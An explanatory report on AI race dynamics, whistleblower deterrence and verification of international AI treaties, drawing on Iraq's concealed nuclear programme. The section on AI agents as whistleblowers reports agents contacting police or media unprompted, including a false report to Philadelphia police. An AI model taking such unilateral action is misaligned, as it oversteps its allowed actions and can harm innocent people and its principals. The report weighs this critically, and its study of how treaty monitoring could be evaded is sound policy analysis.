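Developers may also race when they would all be better off slowing down. Suppose there are five developers, each worth $200 billion, and any one of them can gain $3 billion by moving faster. Each one that does so adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy all five. The added risk costs that developer $2 billion on average, so it goes ahead, although the average cost to the five together is $10 billion. If they all do the same, each faces an average loss of $10 billion and loses much of its advantage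 over the others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this problem and finds that an accord without penalties or limits on speed would not slow the race, although audits under it could lead developers to put more effort into safety. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms may both pause while their capabilities are only slightly beyond what is safe, but they race once their capabilities are too far beyond it. A joint slowdown is easier to sustain if firms also bear the losses they would cause to society.

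Charging developers for those losses would therefore help, but only up to the amount they can pay. For larger losses, governments need powers that do not depend on money, such as refusing to approve a model or ordering a company to stop using it. These powers would apply to every company, so a cautious one would not fall behind its competitors by obeying. Officials would still need a way to check the evidence.

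### Fewer people who know

Whistleblowers usually know a great deal about the wrongdoing they report. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% understood its general nature and extent. Building a leading model has so far involved many people who might have that knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

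AI agents now do part of this work, so fewer people may see any given result. Suppose each person who knows about a lie has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, and half of reported lies lead to a fine.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 43% |
| 20 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% |

The maximum European fine would deter Northmoor's $50 million lie only if the chance of getting caught were at least 8.3%. The chance would still be high enough with 20 witnesses, but not with five. To restore the same deterrence, a reward would have to make each of those five much more likely to report.

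Even if AI can do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including executives, data centre staff and those who oversee the models. But the executives may have ordered the lie, and a technician who replaces chips is unlikely to know about 200 missing test runs. A law could preserve some witnesses by requiring several employees outside management to review the full results. It could also require developers to keep their agents' logs, which may record the work in more detail than a human colleague could remember.

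### AI agents as whistleblowers

AI agents could also report wrongdoing themselves. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) recounts tests in which some agents contacted government authorities or the media after finding evidence of serious harm. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the digital systems they work in should allow it. It also calls for ways to verify their reports and to guard against false reports and manipulation.

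AI agents could send many false reports like the one that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a month and made a false report in one of every 10,000, they would send 100 false reports a month. Developers also stage wrongdoing to test their models, and an agent that failed to recognise the test might report a crime that nobody had committed.

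A reward doesn't give an AI agent a reason to report violations, because the agent has no salary to lose and no use for the money. Whether it reports depends largely on its training, and the company it would be reporting controls that training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it could then blow the whistle. This safeguard is weaker if removing the training takes only two or three loyal employees.

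A safer arrangement would let agents send warnings to a record that an outside evaluator can read and the developer cannot edit. The evaluator would check the evidence before anyone called the police. Agents would then help investigators decide which logs to open, but an agent's accusation alone would not be enough to justify a penalty.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

All these measures depend on a government that wants to find the truth. A state running a secret AI project will not fine itself, so there would be no fine to fund a reward, and it might treat a whistleblower as a spy. Another country could offer money, but would struggle to protect a researcher who could not leave. Beri and Baker recommend American S visas for foreign AI whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues mention asylum, but both mainly help people who can get out.

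Countries that agreed to limit AI would also have to check for projects they had not declared to each other. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In practice the agency verified the materials and installations that Iraq declared. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), written when Baute led the agency's work on Iraq, describes how the country ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without detection. Much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors already visited.

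Iraq had declared nuclear material only at Tuwaitha, but inspectors found nuclear activity at 30 sites after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq could have described every item it declared accurately and still concealed the programme. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare more and gives inspectors wider access.

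Iraq also disclosed more when it expected an insider to reveal what he knew. Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995, and Iraq then made further declarations and handed over large quantities of documents. A company may likewise confess when it thinks someone is about to expose it. But inspectors had uncovered most of the nuclear programme before Kamel left, and Baute cautions that people can embellish or invent intelligence that nobody can verify.

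### Six ways to check an AI treaty

Baker and colleagues apply the distinction between declared and undeclared activity to AI. Inspectors would first check that a country's declared models, data and test results were genuine. They would then check that its known data centres were not doing undeclared work and that it had no secret ones. The proposal has six largely independent layers of verification and covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

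| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips run | Inspectors may not trust the chips |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Compare power use and other measurements with the declared work | Measurements have a margin of error |
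| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Look for violations without the other country's help | Other countries may be unable to verify the findings |

The sensors could show that a list of declared projects was incomplete. A data centre with 100,000 chips can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the sensors showed full use but the declared projects needed only 60 million, inspectors would ask about the other 12 million, which is equivalent to nearly 17,000 chips running all month. But with a 5% margin of error, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed.

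For the whistleblower layer, Baker and colleagues suggest that countries regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Employees could privately check their employer's declarations against what they knew. An engineer who had spent March on a large training run might notice that the declaration for March left it out.

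These visits would work less well against a state that split a secret project among a few loyal people, each of whom knew only a small part. More money might not change their minds, and visas would not help people under constant surveillance. The layers based on chips and devices depend less on anyone's willingness to talk, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress.
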